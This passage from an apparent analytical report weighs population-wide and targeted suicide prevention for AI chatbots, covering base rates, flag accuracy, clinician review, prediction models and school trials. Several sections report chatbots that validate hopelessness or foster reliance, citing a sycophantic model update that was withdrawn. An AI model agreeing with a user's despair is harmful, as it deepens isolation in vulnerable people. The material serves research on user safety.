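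### The dispute over high-risk strategies

Suicide researchers have argued for decades about what follows from these numbers. In *Strategies for preventing suicide* (1997), Lewis, Hawton and Jones estimated the effect of reducing suicide by 25% among patients recently discharged from a psychiatric hospital. These patients are at high risk and easy to identify, and 25% would be a very good result. But the national suicide rate would fall by only about 2.6%, because roughly a tenth of suicides occur in that group.

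Their estimate illustrates a general limit on targeted measures. Such a measure reduces the total by its effect on the people it reaches multiplied by their share of all cases, here 25% of about a tenth, or about 2.5%. If the same 25% reduction applied to the top 5% of mental health visits in the American study, it would prevent about 11% of the attempts that follow such visits. Better information about who is at risk can therefore help a targeted measure prevent several times as many cases, even when the help itself is no better.

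Rosenman concluded from arithmetic like this that focusing on people at high risk "squanders resources". He pointed to road deaths in Australia, which fell after the introduction of seat belts, random breath tests and better roads, without anyone identifying dangerous drivers in advance. But his numerical example can also support targeting. If help reduced suicide by 25% in either group, it would prevent one death for every 40 high-risk people it reached, compared with one for every 4,000 low-risk people. Help that costs a lot per person, such as a clinician's time, should go to the 500 high-risk people. A measure that costs almost nothing per person could sensibly go to everyone, and it would prevent as many deaths as the targeted program if it reduced everyone's risk by about 8%.

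Some of the support for population strategies comes from assuming that the same reduction in the suicide rate takes equal effort in different groups. Yip, So and colleagues (2014), in *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics*, modeled how people in Hong Kong move between health, mental illness and death. Lowering the suicide rate by 1 per 100,000 among people without mental illness prevented 67 deaths a year, while the same reduction among people with mental illness prevented about two. They concluded that targeting the whole population was more effective.

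These results are not equivalent, however, because the model's suicide rates were about 8 per 100,000 for people without mental illness and 250 for those with it. A reduction of 1 per 100,000 therefore removes 12% of the risk for the healthy group but only 0.4% for the patients. If a program instead reduced the risk in each group by 12%, it would prevent 67 deaths among healthy people and about 71 among the patients, by the model's figures. The patients make up only 3.4% of the model's population but about half of its suicides. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if reducing risk among healthy people is at least as practicable as reducing it among patients.

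Trials and evaluations have not settled whether population-wide or targeted strategies work better. In *The role of the high-risk approach in suicide prevention*, Pitman and Caine (2012) report that evaluations of population strategies have produced more positive findings, but they suspect that research methods explain part of the difference. Suicide is so rare that a study of a targeted program would need about 45,000 high-risk people to detect an effect, and national statistics do not show who received the help. A study of a population-wide measure needs a far larger sample, but national statistics can usually supply it.

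Defenders of targeting also object to how critics describe it. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that sorting people into "high" and "low" risk discards information. They would have a model estimate each person's probability of suicide and let clinicians set the threshold for each intervention. This is a good answer to the complaint that every cutoff is arbitrary, because a clinician deciding whether to make a phone call can reasonably use a lower cutoff than one considering a hospital admission. But it does not help people who die despite a low estimated probability. In the editorial *Why targeted suicide prevention for high-risk men should complement population-level strategies*, Fazel accepts that population measures are important but considers them insufficient. He would give priority to specialized help for men with mental illness,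 recent self-harm or involvement with the criminal justice system.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kapur and House (1998), in *Against a high-risk strategy in the prevention of suicide*, recommended a combined approach. So did Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, who worried that services giving up on risk categories might also give up on good individual care. The remaining dispute is over where to spend the next dollar, which depends on both where the cases are and how large an effect each measure has.

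Institutions may favor targeted measures for reasons that have little to do with how well they work. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes an "individualising pull", in which money, evaluation and political attention flow toward the people who seem most at risk. A chatbot company is susceptible to the same pull, since it can count the alerts it sent but cannot identify the users who avoided a crisis because the model gave them better answers.

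### Applying the formula to a chatbot

Suppose a true case in the example service is 100 times as likely as a non-case to attempt suicide over the next few months, the same ratio as in Rosenman's example. The 150,000 true cases would then account for about 13% of the attempts, and the other 99.85 million users for 87%. A targeted measure that reached every true case and reduced attempts among them by 25% would prevent about 3% of all attempts. A population-wide measure that reduced everyone's risk by 3% would prevent about as many.

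The true cases would account for most of the attempts only if their risk were more than 666 times that of other users. A ratio that high may be possible over a few days, since someone who has just described a plan may be in extreme danger. It is much less plausible over a year, because many people who will attempt suicide have not yet written anything about it or never will.

But a 3% reduction for everyone is harder to achieve than it sounds, because a chatbot company has no influence over most of the reasons people become suicidal.

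### Risk that users bring and harm that the product adds

Some users are already at risk when they open a chatbot, because they have lost a job or a partner, or have had years of depression and earlier suicide attempts. The chatbot can also add harm, for example by agreeing with a hopeless thought or by becoming something a person relies on instead of other people. Both can be present in one conversation, and it may be impossible to say afterward how much each contributed. The distinction still matters because Rose's argument for the population strategy applies very differently to existing risk and to harm the chatbot adds.

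Rose wanted to control the causes that make a disease common. A company can rarely do that for risks that users bring with them, such as the loss of a job. A population-wide measure against these risks, such as a break reminder, gives a small amount of help to a very large number of people, so it makes sense to find the people who need more. But the company does control how its own model behaves. If the model tends to agree that a user's family would be better off without her, correcting that tendency removes a cause of harm and protects users whom no system would have flagged.

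Rose's rule about the burden of proof also applies here. Training a model to stop endorsing despair is like removing a harmful exposure, which can be presumed safe, while adding reminders or check-ins is like giving everybody a new drug, which needs evidence of safety. The presumption is weaker for a chatbot than for quitting smoking, though, because the harmful trait may be closely related to a helpful one. A model trained to agree less readily with sad users might also become colder toward them.

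Harm is unusually hard to detect when every user is exposed to its cause. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would conclude that it was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause the cancers but would not explain why one smoker became ill and another did not. Similarly, a company that compares users in crisis with its other users might find that those in crisis are lonelier or more likely to have attempted suicide. It would not find the model's contribution, because both groups talked to the same model. To detect that contribution, it would have to compare different versions of the model, or similar people who do and do not use it.

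In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update after users reported excessive validation. In its own review, cited in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not treated the problem as a safety concern serious enough to block the launch. In Rose's terms, withdrawing the update removed a harmful exposure.

### Harm that builds up before a crisis

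Vecchione and colleagues argue that safeguards designed around a crisis come too late to prevent much of the harm that chatbots add. They interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks, and eight gave a final interview.

Most participants had started with practical tasks such as planning or drafting emails. They moved on to relationships, venting and self-reflection, often without noticing the change. One participant noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The chatbot was always available, usually agreed with them and gave them few reasons to stop. Participants described becoming dependent on it and having it confirm only their own side of a conflict. Many knew about these risks but kept using it because therapy cost too much or they did not want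 to burden their friends.

Suppose a user complains about her friends every night for two months, and each time the chatbot agrees that they don't really care about her. She stops calling them. A crisis detector might find nothing to flag in any of these conversations. If she eventually writes that she wants to die, the system may correctly flag her message and show her a helpline number, but by then she has lost some of the people who might have noticed that she was in trouble.

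The study makes this sequence believable but cannot show how common it is. All 18 participants already used chatbots for emotional support, there was no comparison group, and the study did not measure whether reliance leads to suicidal thoughts. Participants also described benefits, including immediate support, help in putting feelings into words and a way to talk without fear of judgment. According to the study, what looks like overreliance may reflect a lack of other support, so a measure that simply reduced use could take away the only support some people have.

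The argument doesn't rule out targeting either. A company could look for growing reliance instead of waiting for a crisis, for example by flagging users whose conversations become longer, more personal and later at night over several weeks. But these signs are much more common than suicidal planning, and many people who show them are fine. An early flag therefore suits a light response, such as a suggestion to talk to a friend. Changing how the model answers would reach the same users even earlier, without a flag.

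### Whether heavy emotional use is concentrated

If a small group of users accounts for most of the harm that a chatbot adds, a company could concentrate its safeguards on that group. Published figures suggest that intense emotional use is uncommon. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations were affective. But neither figure shows how the harm is distributed. OpenAI's estimate leaves out people just short of its cutoff, and Anthropic's affective conversations could come from a few people who talk about their feelings daily or from many who do so once.

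Even if emotional use is highly concentrated, the harm may be less so. Suppose 0.15% of the example service's users are strongly attached to the chatbot, and each is 50 times as likely as other users to be harmed by it. They would account for only 7% of the people harmed. If the high-risk group were instead the 5% of users with the most emotional use, with the same relative risk, they would account for 72%. The ratio of 50 is invented, but a company could estimate the real ratios by dividing its users into bands by how much they use the chatbot for emotional support and measuring how many in each band become more isolated or more hopeless over time. The company would need to include people who hardly use the chatbot that way, because there are so many of them that even a small risk could add up to a large share of the harm.

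## Working out what a risk flag can tell you

To target safeguards at particular users, a company first has to identify them. Because so few users are at risk in any given week, a detection system can classify almost every conversation correctly and still flag mostly people who are not at risk.

### From accuracy to the chance that a flag is right

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, converts sensitivity, specificity and the base rate into a positive predictive value. It follows from simple counting. The share of all users who are true cases with a flag is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who are non-cases with a flag is the rest of the population times the system's error rate among them, which is one minus the specificity. Together these two groups make up all the flags, so the chance that a flag is right is the first group divided by both:

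**Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]**

If the example service's system has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it flags 148,500 of the 150,000 true cases in a week. It also flags 1% of the 99,850,000 non-cases, or 998,500 people. Only 12.9% of the 1,147,000 flags are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the system's accuracy.

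| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 120,000 | 4,992,500 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 99% | 148,500 | 998,500 | 12.9% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 120,000 | 99,850 | 54.6% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 148,500 | 99,850 | 59.8% |

The system in the first row has the same accuracy as the one in the invented test of 1,000 users described earlier. In that test, 64% of flags were correct because one user in ten was a true case. Among the service's real users, about one flag in 43 would be correct.

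How often a flag is right depends mostly on specificity. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the false flags. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 99% hardly changes the share of flags that are right, though it matters a great deal to the 28,500 additional people the system finds. A system's positive likelihood ratio is how many times as likely it is to flag a true case as a non-case. Non-cases outnumber true cases by 666 to 1, so most flags will be wrong unless this ratio is at least 666. It is 99 for the system in the second row and 990 for the one in the last.

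A flag that is right 12.9% of the time is still very informative. A flagged user is 86 times as likely as the average user to be a true case, while an unflagged user has a chance of about one in 66,000. Some of the users flagged "falsely" will also have a passing wish to be dead, and might be glad of a helpline number.

### What a second check adds

A human reviewer who sees only flagged conversations has a much easier task than the system did, because 12.9% of the flagged users are true cases, compared with 0.15% of the users the system screened. How much the review helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which is hard to measure when the only standard is another clinician's opinion.

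Agreement between clinicians gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which would make each of them right 82% to 87% of the time if they were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently. However, they were not judging whether users were at risk, so these figures are only a stand-in for accuracy at that task.

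Suppose reviewers at the example service correctly judge 85% of the true flags and 85% of the false ones. They would keep 126,225 true flags and 149,775 false ones, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. But they would also dismiss 22,275 people who were showing signs of planning or intent. If the service acted only when two such reviewers agreed that a user was at risk, 83% of the remaining flags would be correct, but it would miss about 41,000 true cases. The service would also have to pay people to read more than a million conversations a week.

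Clinicians agree more often when they only have to judge whether suicidal thoughts are present. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), psychologists read conversations from Ash, an AI app built for mental health support. They judged whether each conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and, if so, whether Ash had offered crisis resources. They agreed in 332 of 343 cases, or 97%. By the same reasoning, each psychologist would be right more than 98% of the time, and their review would raise the share of correct flags at the example service to about 91%.

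It is harder to judge how serious the danger is or when it began. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists marked risk in simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. They usually agreed that there was a risk, but not always on which message first showed it.

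In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated simulated users designed to present no, low, high or immediate risk. The ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most mismatches were one level too low. Some mismatches may have occurred because the simulated users didn't express the intended risk clearly. Still, human review seems better suited to recognizing that a flagged user is writing a novel than to deciding whether someone's suicidal thoughts are serious enough to alert her sister, which is the judgment an escalation depends on.

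These calculations also assume that reviewers and the system make unrelated mistakes. But they read the same words, so both may mistake a bleak joke for a sign of real risk. Asking the user directly would add new information, although a person who fears the consequences may deny everything. Chatbots often fail to ask. An automated grader found that in half of Bentley and colleagues' 90 simulated conversations, the chatbot had not properly established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, all since succeeded by newer models.

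Companies can automate the second check too. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, tested a small classifier that sends its flags to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether the danger is real. The second model is meant to dismiss figures of speech and accounts of a past crisis. In the simulated conversations, the two models together had 91% sensitivity for self-harm and raised no false self-harm flags.

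That perfect score doesn't rule out false flags. When a test produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of chances to make one, which statisticians call the rule of three. At most 376 of the conversations could have produced a false flag for self-harm, so the true rate could be 0.8%. At the example service, that would mean about 800,000 false flags a week, and only 15% of flags would be correct. To be confident that most flags would be correct, a company would need to test about 2,000 typical non-cases without a false flag.

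### Detecting suicidal thoughts in real conversations

In all these calculations, a flag is correct if a careful clinician would see the same signs in the conversation. This is detection, and someone can check it immediately by reading the text. Prediction concerns whether a person will later attempt or die by suicide. Reading the conversation can't settle that, because it also depends on later events, such as whether a friend calls that evening.

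Confusing the two makes a flag seem much more informative than it is. Suppose 5% of true cases at the example service will attempt suicide within a year. Even with a perfect detector, only 5% of the people flagged would attempt suicide in that time. If only 12.9% of flags were correct, the figure would be about 0.6%, plus a very small contribution from attempts among non-cases. The woman who called herself a burden in an email about sick leave may be thinking about suicide, in which case a flag would be correct, but she would still probably not attempt it.

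The Ash study is unusual because it tested detection in real conversations. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the company was largely checking its own product. Ash has two safeguards that operate separately. The chat model can offer crisis resources in its reply, and a classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner.

The researchers sampled 20,000 sessions, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model acting as a judge read each session four times. If the judge flagged a session that the live classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

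The psychologists confirmed 80 sessions with suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. The conversational model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved non-suicidal self-injury. This supports having two safeguards, but the classifier's own performance was less impressive. It had flagged 456 of the sessions that the judge also flagged. Even if all of those were true cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the true cases among the sessions the judge flagged.

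The audit also shows how the threshold affects reviewers' workload. In September, a session went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. The psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 231 of the 276 sessions they reviewed. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four because the psychologists could not keep up with the false positives. The September results suggest that the stricter rule missed few failures, since none of the 318 sessions with only one or two flags was a case where the user received no crisis resources.

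Reviewing only flagged sessions cannot reveal the cases the judge missed, so Stamatis and colleagues gave clinicians 600 sessions chosen at random from the 20,000, without telling them what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five other sessions.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6, or 100% | 54% to 100% |
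| Specificity | 589 of 594, or 99.2% | 98.1% to 99.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6 of 11, or 54.5% | About 23% to 83% |

(The study gives no interval for the last figure, so the one shown here was calculated with the method it used for the other two.) The judge found all six cases, but with so few, it could have done so by luck even if it would miss almost half of all cases in the long run. The results also describe a judge that read finished sessions four times, and the live classifier does not work that way.

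More than half of the judge's flags were correct partly because 1% of the sampled sessions contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, almost seven times the 0.15% base rate at the example service. At that lower rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 15% of flags would be correct. Given the uncertainty about specificity alone, that share could be anywhere from 7% to 33%.

Even this estimate treats each session as a separate user. A person who has ten sessions in a week gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake. If those mistakes were independent and one flagged session were enough to flag the user, about 8% of non-cases with ten sessions would be flagged. If everyone used the service that often, fewer than 2% of flagged users would be true cases. The real effect is probably smaller because mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, a novelist who causes one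 false flag is likely to cause several.

Other differences could make the judge look better on a general chatbot. It must be easier to recognize that a request for a pasta recipe contains no suicidal thoughts than to rule them out when Ash's users talk about their feelings. Neither a published accuracy figure nor a result from a mental health app will show a company how often its own flags are right, so it needs to measure specificity on its own traffic and count its flags by user.

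### Indirect signs and long conversations

One Ash user invented a private code in which shapes stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and colors for how strong they were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Private codes are rare, but many people describe their distress indirectly or mention it in pieces while asking for something else.

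*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this affects the help people are offered. The researchers and three community mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 turns and gives five signs of trouble. In one depression scenario, for example, the user mentions poor sleep, little appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawing from others. The researchers either put all five signs in the last message or spread them across five messages throughout the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response.

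| Model | Acceptable replies when the signs came together | Acceptable replies when they were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, so the models' behavior did not simply reflect a reasonable human judgment that scattered signs matter less. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress altogether in 57% of the conversations with scattered signs, compared with 1% when the signs came together.

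However, the study measured replies, and a product may flag a conversation even when the model's reply does not mention the distress. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts, reasoning or the separate classifiers that companies add, so ChatGPT or Grok might do better in ordinary use. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, but its grades closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 80.

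Peart and colleagues also review studies specifically on suicide. Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with and without suicidal ideation into real therapy transcripts and found that models recognized the ideation less reliably when it came later in the conversation. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

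If a detector had the same gap, and half of the true cases at the example service gave only implicit signs, it would miss about 39,000 people a week instead of 6,000. The positive predictive value would barely change, so a company that looked only at how often its flags were right would not notice the increase. Nearly all the additional people the detector missed would be those who speak indirectly.

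Areias and colleagues found no significant drop in their classifier's performance as conversations grew longer. The classifier takes all the earlier turns into account, which probably helps. But the conversations averaged only 14 turns, and the group of longest conversations started at 19, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to carry warning signs across that longer period.

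A system that connects scattered signs will also pick up harmless combinations. Many people sleep badly, skip lunch and cancel plans in the same month because they have a deadline. Peart and colleagues recommend testing models on such combinations too, to check that better detection does not bring constant interruptions. With 666 non-cases for every true case, even a small loss of specificity would produce far more new false flags than new true ones.

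### Predicting attempts and deaths

Researchers have spent much longer trying to predict suicide from medical records than to detect suicidal thoughts in chatbot conversations. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models were good at ranking people by risk, but typically no more than 1% of the people a model labeled as being at high risk of dying by suicide went on to do so.

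Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms' pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and their specificity from 91% to 95%. The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people already known to have harmed themselves and compare them with others, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a group of patients over time, sensitivity was only 45% or 46%, so the algorithms rated as low-risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

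A high-risk label multiplied the odds of suicide or self-harm by 6.5 to 9.9 (the positive likelihood ratio). Spittal and colleagues calculated how an algorithm with a ratio of 10 would perform in different populations.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
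| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

If a chatbot company used such an algorithm to predict suicide among users whose suicide risk matched the general population's, 999 of every 1,000 users it flagged would not die by suicide in the following year. The result in the last row looks much better, but the outcome is so common in that group that clinicians hardly need an algorithm to know these patients need care.

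Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate either to screen for people at risk or to decide who receives treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to a hospital after self-harm and offering all of them care that is known to help. Only three of the 53 underlying studies had a low risk of bias, but weak studies usually make prediction look more accurate than it is.

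Clinicians find prediction hard too. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Those judgments could still have had some value, because staff give the same rating to a very large number of patients who survive. But a human reviewer at a chatbot company, who has never met the user, is unlikely to predict suicide attempts better than clinicians do.

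### When a flag that is usually wrong can still be useful

In 2019, the epidemiologist Ronald Kessler argued that prediction models shouldn't be dismissed for their low predictive value, because their usefulness also depends on how severe the outcome is and how well the available help works. Doctors already accept this reasoning in stroke prevention, where American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to some patients whose risk of a stroke without treatment is only 0.6% to 2% a year.

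Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) quantified Kessler's argument in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They modeled what happens when an algorithm flags American patients and their doctors then evaluate them in person. In one version, the patients make a safety plan and receive a few follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and reduce suicide attempts by 17%. In the other, they receive cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment, which costs $1,088 and reduces attempts by 53%. The researchers considered a program worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

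For the phone calls, it was enough if 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, or if 0.07% would die by suicide. For the therapy, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%. Several existing models exceed these thresholds.

At a risk of 0.8%, eight of every 1,000 flagged patients would attempt suicide in the following year without help, and the calls would prevent between one and two of those attempts. The evaluations and calls for all 1,000 would cost about $172,000, or roughly $126,000 for each attempt prevented. The program would prevent about one death for every 8,000 people flagged. The benefit per person is small, but so is the cost, at about $172.

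The required predictive value depends heavily on how well the calls work. If they reduced attempts by half as much, it would double to 1.6%. The 17% reduction comes from trials with people who had gone to an emergency department after a suicide attempt, and the assumption that 99.4% of patients would accept the calls comes from a trial with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had made an attempt. People who are flagged by an algorithm and haven't asked for help might respond quite differently. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend pilot projects rather than large-scale use.

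The model also makes a more important assumption, that a false flag harms nobody. At the threshold, the program spends about $172 on each flagged person. If a year in full health is valued at $150,000, that is worth about ten hours. If the average flagged person lost more than ten hours of well-being, through worry or shame for example, the program would do more harm than good. A loss that large seems unlikely after a friendly call from a nurse, but it would be almost certain after a hospital admission or a visit from the police.

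Spittal and colleagues answer Ross's group by pointing to the people an algorithm misses. The phone calls can be cost-effective with a sensitivity of only 17%, but then 83% of the people who will attempt suicide receive nothing, and many of them could have benefited. In a hospital that treats people after self-harm, a good alternative is to offer help to every patient. A company with 100 million chatbot users cannot phone all of them, so it needs some way of choosing whom to call.

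The two sides therefore disagree less about accuracy than about what happens after someone is flagged. Low predictive value is a serious objection if the response is expensive or harmful, if it doesn't help the people the algorithm flags, or if everyone could have received it instead. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who defend prediction models, accept much of this. They say low predictive value may not be a problem when being labeled high-risk is harmless, and that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

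*Suicide prediction models* (2019), a review by Kessler and others, is more cautious than his objection might suggest. It found that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. But it argued that nobody could fairly judge the potential of better tools without knowing how well the interventions worked. It recommended screening in stages, using a cheap first test to decide who receives a more thorough one. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), by Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, still describes the models' potential role as disputed.

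Ross's threshold can be compared with a chatbot's flags, although they measure different things. If 12.9% of the example service's flags are correct, and about 6% of the correctly flagged users attempt suicide within a year, then about 0.8% of all flagged users do, which meets the threshold. The 6% figure is plausible for people who have described a plan or an intention. A flag that is wrong seven times out of eight could therefore justify an offer of help as cheap and harmless as the phone calls, provided that the offer worked equally well for chatbot users. It would not justify a message to the user's mother on the same grounds, because a mistaken message could easily deprive both of them of more than ten hours of well-being.

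## What trials and field data show about measures given to everyone

A measure given to everyone avoids the errors made in flagging who needs it, but it may still not work. The most encouraging results come from a school program and from barriers at places where suicides recur, and neither is much like a chatbot feature.

### Lessons, staff training and screening in schools

The SEYLE trial (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe) is especially useful because it tested a population-wide measure alongside a targeted one. Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015, *School-based suicide prevention programmes*) randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries to four groups. The 11,110 pupils had a median age of 15.

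| Group | What the school received | Schools | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAM | Youth Aware of Mental Health, a program for all pupils | 45 | 2,721 |
| QPR | Question, Persuade, and Refer, a training course for teachers and other staff | 40 | 2,692 |
| ProfScreen | Screening by professionals, who referred pupils at risk | 43 | 2,764 |
| Control | None of these programs | 40 | 2,933 |

After three months, no program had made a significant difference. After 12 months, only YAM had.

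| Outcome at 12 months | YAM | Control | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suicide attempts | 14 pupils (0.70%) | 34 pupils (1.51%) | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| New severe suicidal ideation | 15 pupils (0.75%) | 31 pupils (1.37%) | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.92) |

Both outcomes were rare, so the odds ratios are almost the same as relative risks, and YAM roughly halved the risk of each. It prevented about one attempt for every 120 pupils over the year, a very large effect for a measure given to everyone.

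However, the comparison rests on only 48 attempts. If six more pupils in the YAM schools had reported an attempt, the difference would no longer have been significant. The trial also compared three programs with the control group, which made it more likely that at least one would look effective by chance. A common correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. The result for attempts meets that threshold (p = 0.014), but the result for ideation does not (p = 0.025).

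No pupil in any group died by suicide, so the trial cannot show whether YAM prevents deaths. SEYLE collected its data with a self-report questionnaire, according to *Important Variables When Screening for Students at Suicidal Risk*, which describes the French part of the trial. The questionnaire would have missed any attempt a pupil chose to hide, and lessons about mental health might change how willing pupils are to report one.

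The trial does not show that helping everyone works better than screening, because the analysis left out pupils who had ever attempted suicide or had severe suicidal ideation in the two weeks before the trial began. Screening is most likely to find these pupils, but any help ProfScreen gave them would not have counted in its result.

The trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit from screening. In a group of 2,000 pupils, a program that reduced attempts by 25% would lower the number who attempt suicide from 30 to about 23, a difference that could easily be chance. YAM's significant result and ProfScreen's lack of one do not show that YAM is better, because that would require comparing the two directly.

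The trial provides some support for Rose's argument. None of the 34 pupils in the control group who attempted suicide had an earlier attempt or recent severe ideation when the trial started. Screening only for those signs at that point would have missed all of them, while a program for the whole class reached pupils like them.

Other researchers have yet to confirm the effect in a trial of similar quality. An independent appraisal, the National Elf Service's *Suicide prevention in schools*, described SEYLE as good evidence but left open whether its result could be replicated and whether YAM was the most cost-effective approach. *The Youth Aware of Mental Health program in Australian Secondary Schools* (McGillivray, Shand and colleagues, 2021) followed pupils for six months but had no control group, so it could not separate YAM's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. *Youth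 Aware of Mental Health for Danish School Adolescents* (Harris, Heinrichsen and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the plan for a randomized pilot to find out whether a trial is feasible in Denmark.

### Restricting access to means

Physical barriers have stronger evidence than any program that tries to change how people think. Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, reviewed the measures available to managers of public sites: restricting access to means with barriers, putting up signs and telephones that encourage people to seek help, increasing the chance that somebody will step in, and encouraging responsible media reporting. A barrier protects everyone who comes to the site, including people who have told nobody how they feel.

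According to *Social Media Sentiments on Suicides at the New York City Landmark, Vessel*, several studies found that restricting access to sites used for suicide reduced suicides there by around 90%, usually without people going elsewhere. A shopping center in Hong Kong put up a barrier after three suicides in 2004 and had no further attempts over the next decade. One building with so few cases is weak evidence, but the same pattern appears at many sites. *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, a national survey in Switzerland, cites earlier studies in which few people moved to nearby sites, and some in which suicides there fell too. The Swiss researchers did not check this, and they had very few cases at individual structures.

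Barriers that reduce suicides by 90% at the sites they protect may hardly change a country's total. If those sites accounted for 1% of all suicides, the total would fall by 0.9%. *Trends in, and Risk Factors for, Suicide in Public Places* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues) found that the proportion of Australian suicides that happened in public places stayed constant over 17 years, despite considerable efforts to restrict access. This is consistent with the studies of individual sites, because most public places have no barrier.

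Governments apply the same principle when they restrict the sale or packaging of dangerous products. The 90% figure does not apply to these restrictions, because it comes from places where a barrier stops almost everyone.

The nearest chatbot equivalent to a physical barrier is a refusal to give information about suicide methods. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, cite systematic reviews that describe restricting access to means "physically and cognitively" as crucial, and cognitive access includes knowledge. But a refusal removes only one source of information, and the user may find another within seconds, whereas a barrier removes the means itself at that location.

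Search engines are an obvious alternative. Cheng and Yom-Tov classified the pages that Bing most often displayed in response to suicide-related searches in 2016 and 2017. Most discouraged suicide or offered help, but in Taiwan 13.8% encouraged or romanticized suicide or gave details of methods. In three of the four places studied, people clicked on such pages much more often than the pages' share of the results would suggest.

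The value of a refusal therefore depends on how many people stop looking for the information, which we cannot learn from the studies of barriers. If 80% of the people a chatbot refused found the same information elsewhere, and the refusal had no other effect, it could protect at most the remaining 20%. But a refusal might also delay someone for a few minutes, and the chatbot can use the same reply to ask whether they are safe. These are good reasons to refuse, but they don't justify expecting an effect close to 90%.

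### Programs for everyone that did not help

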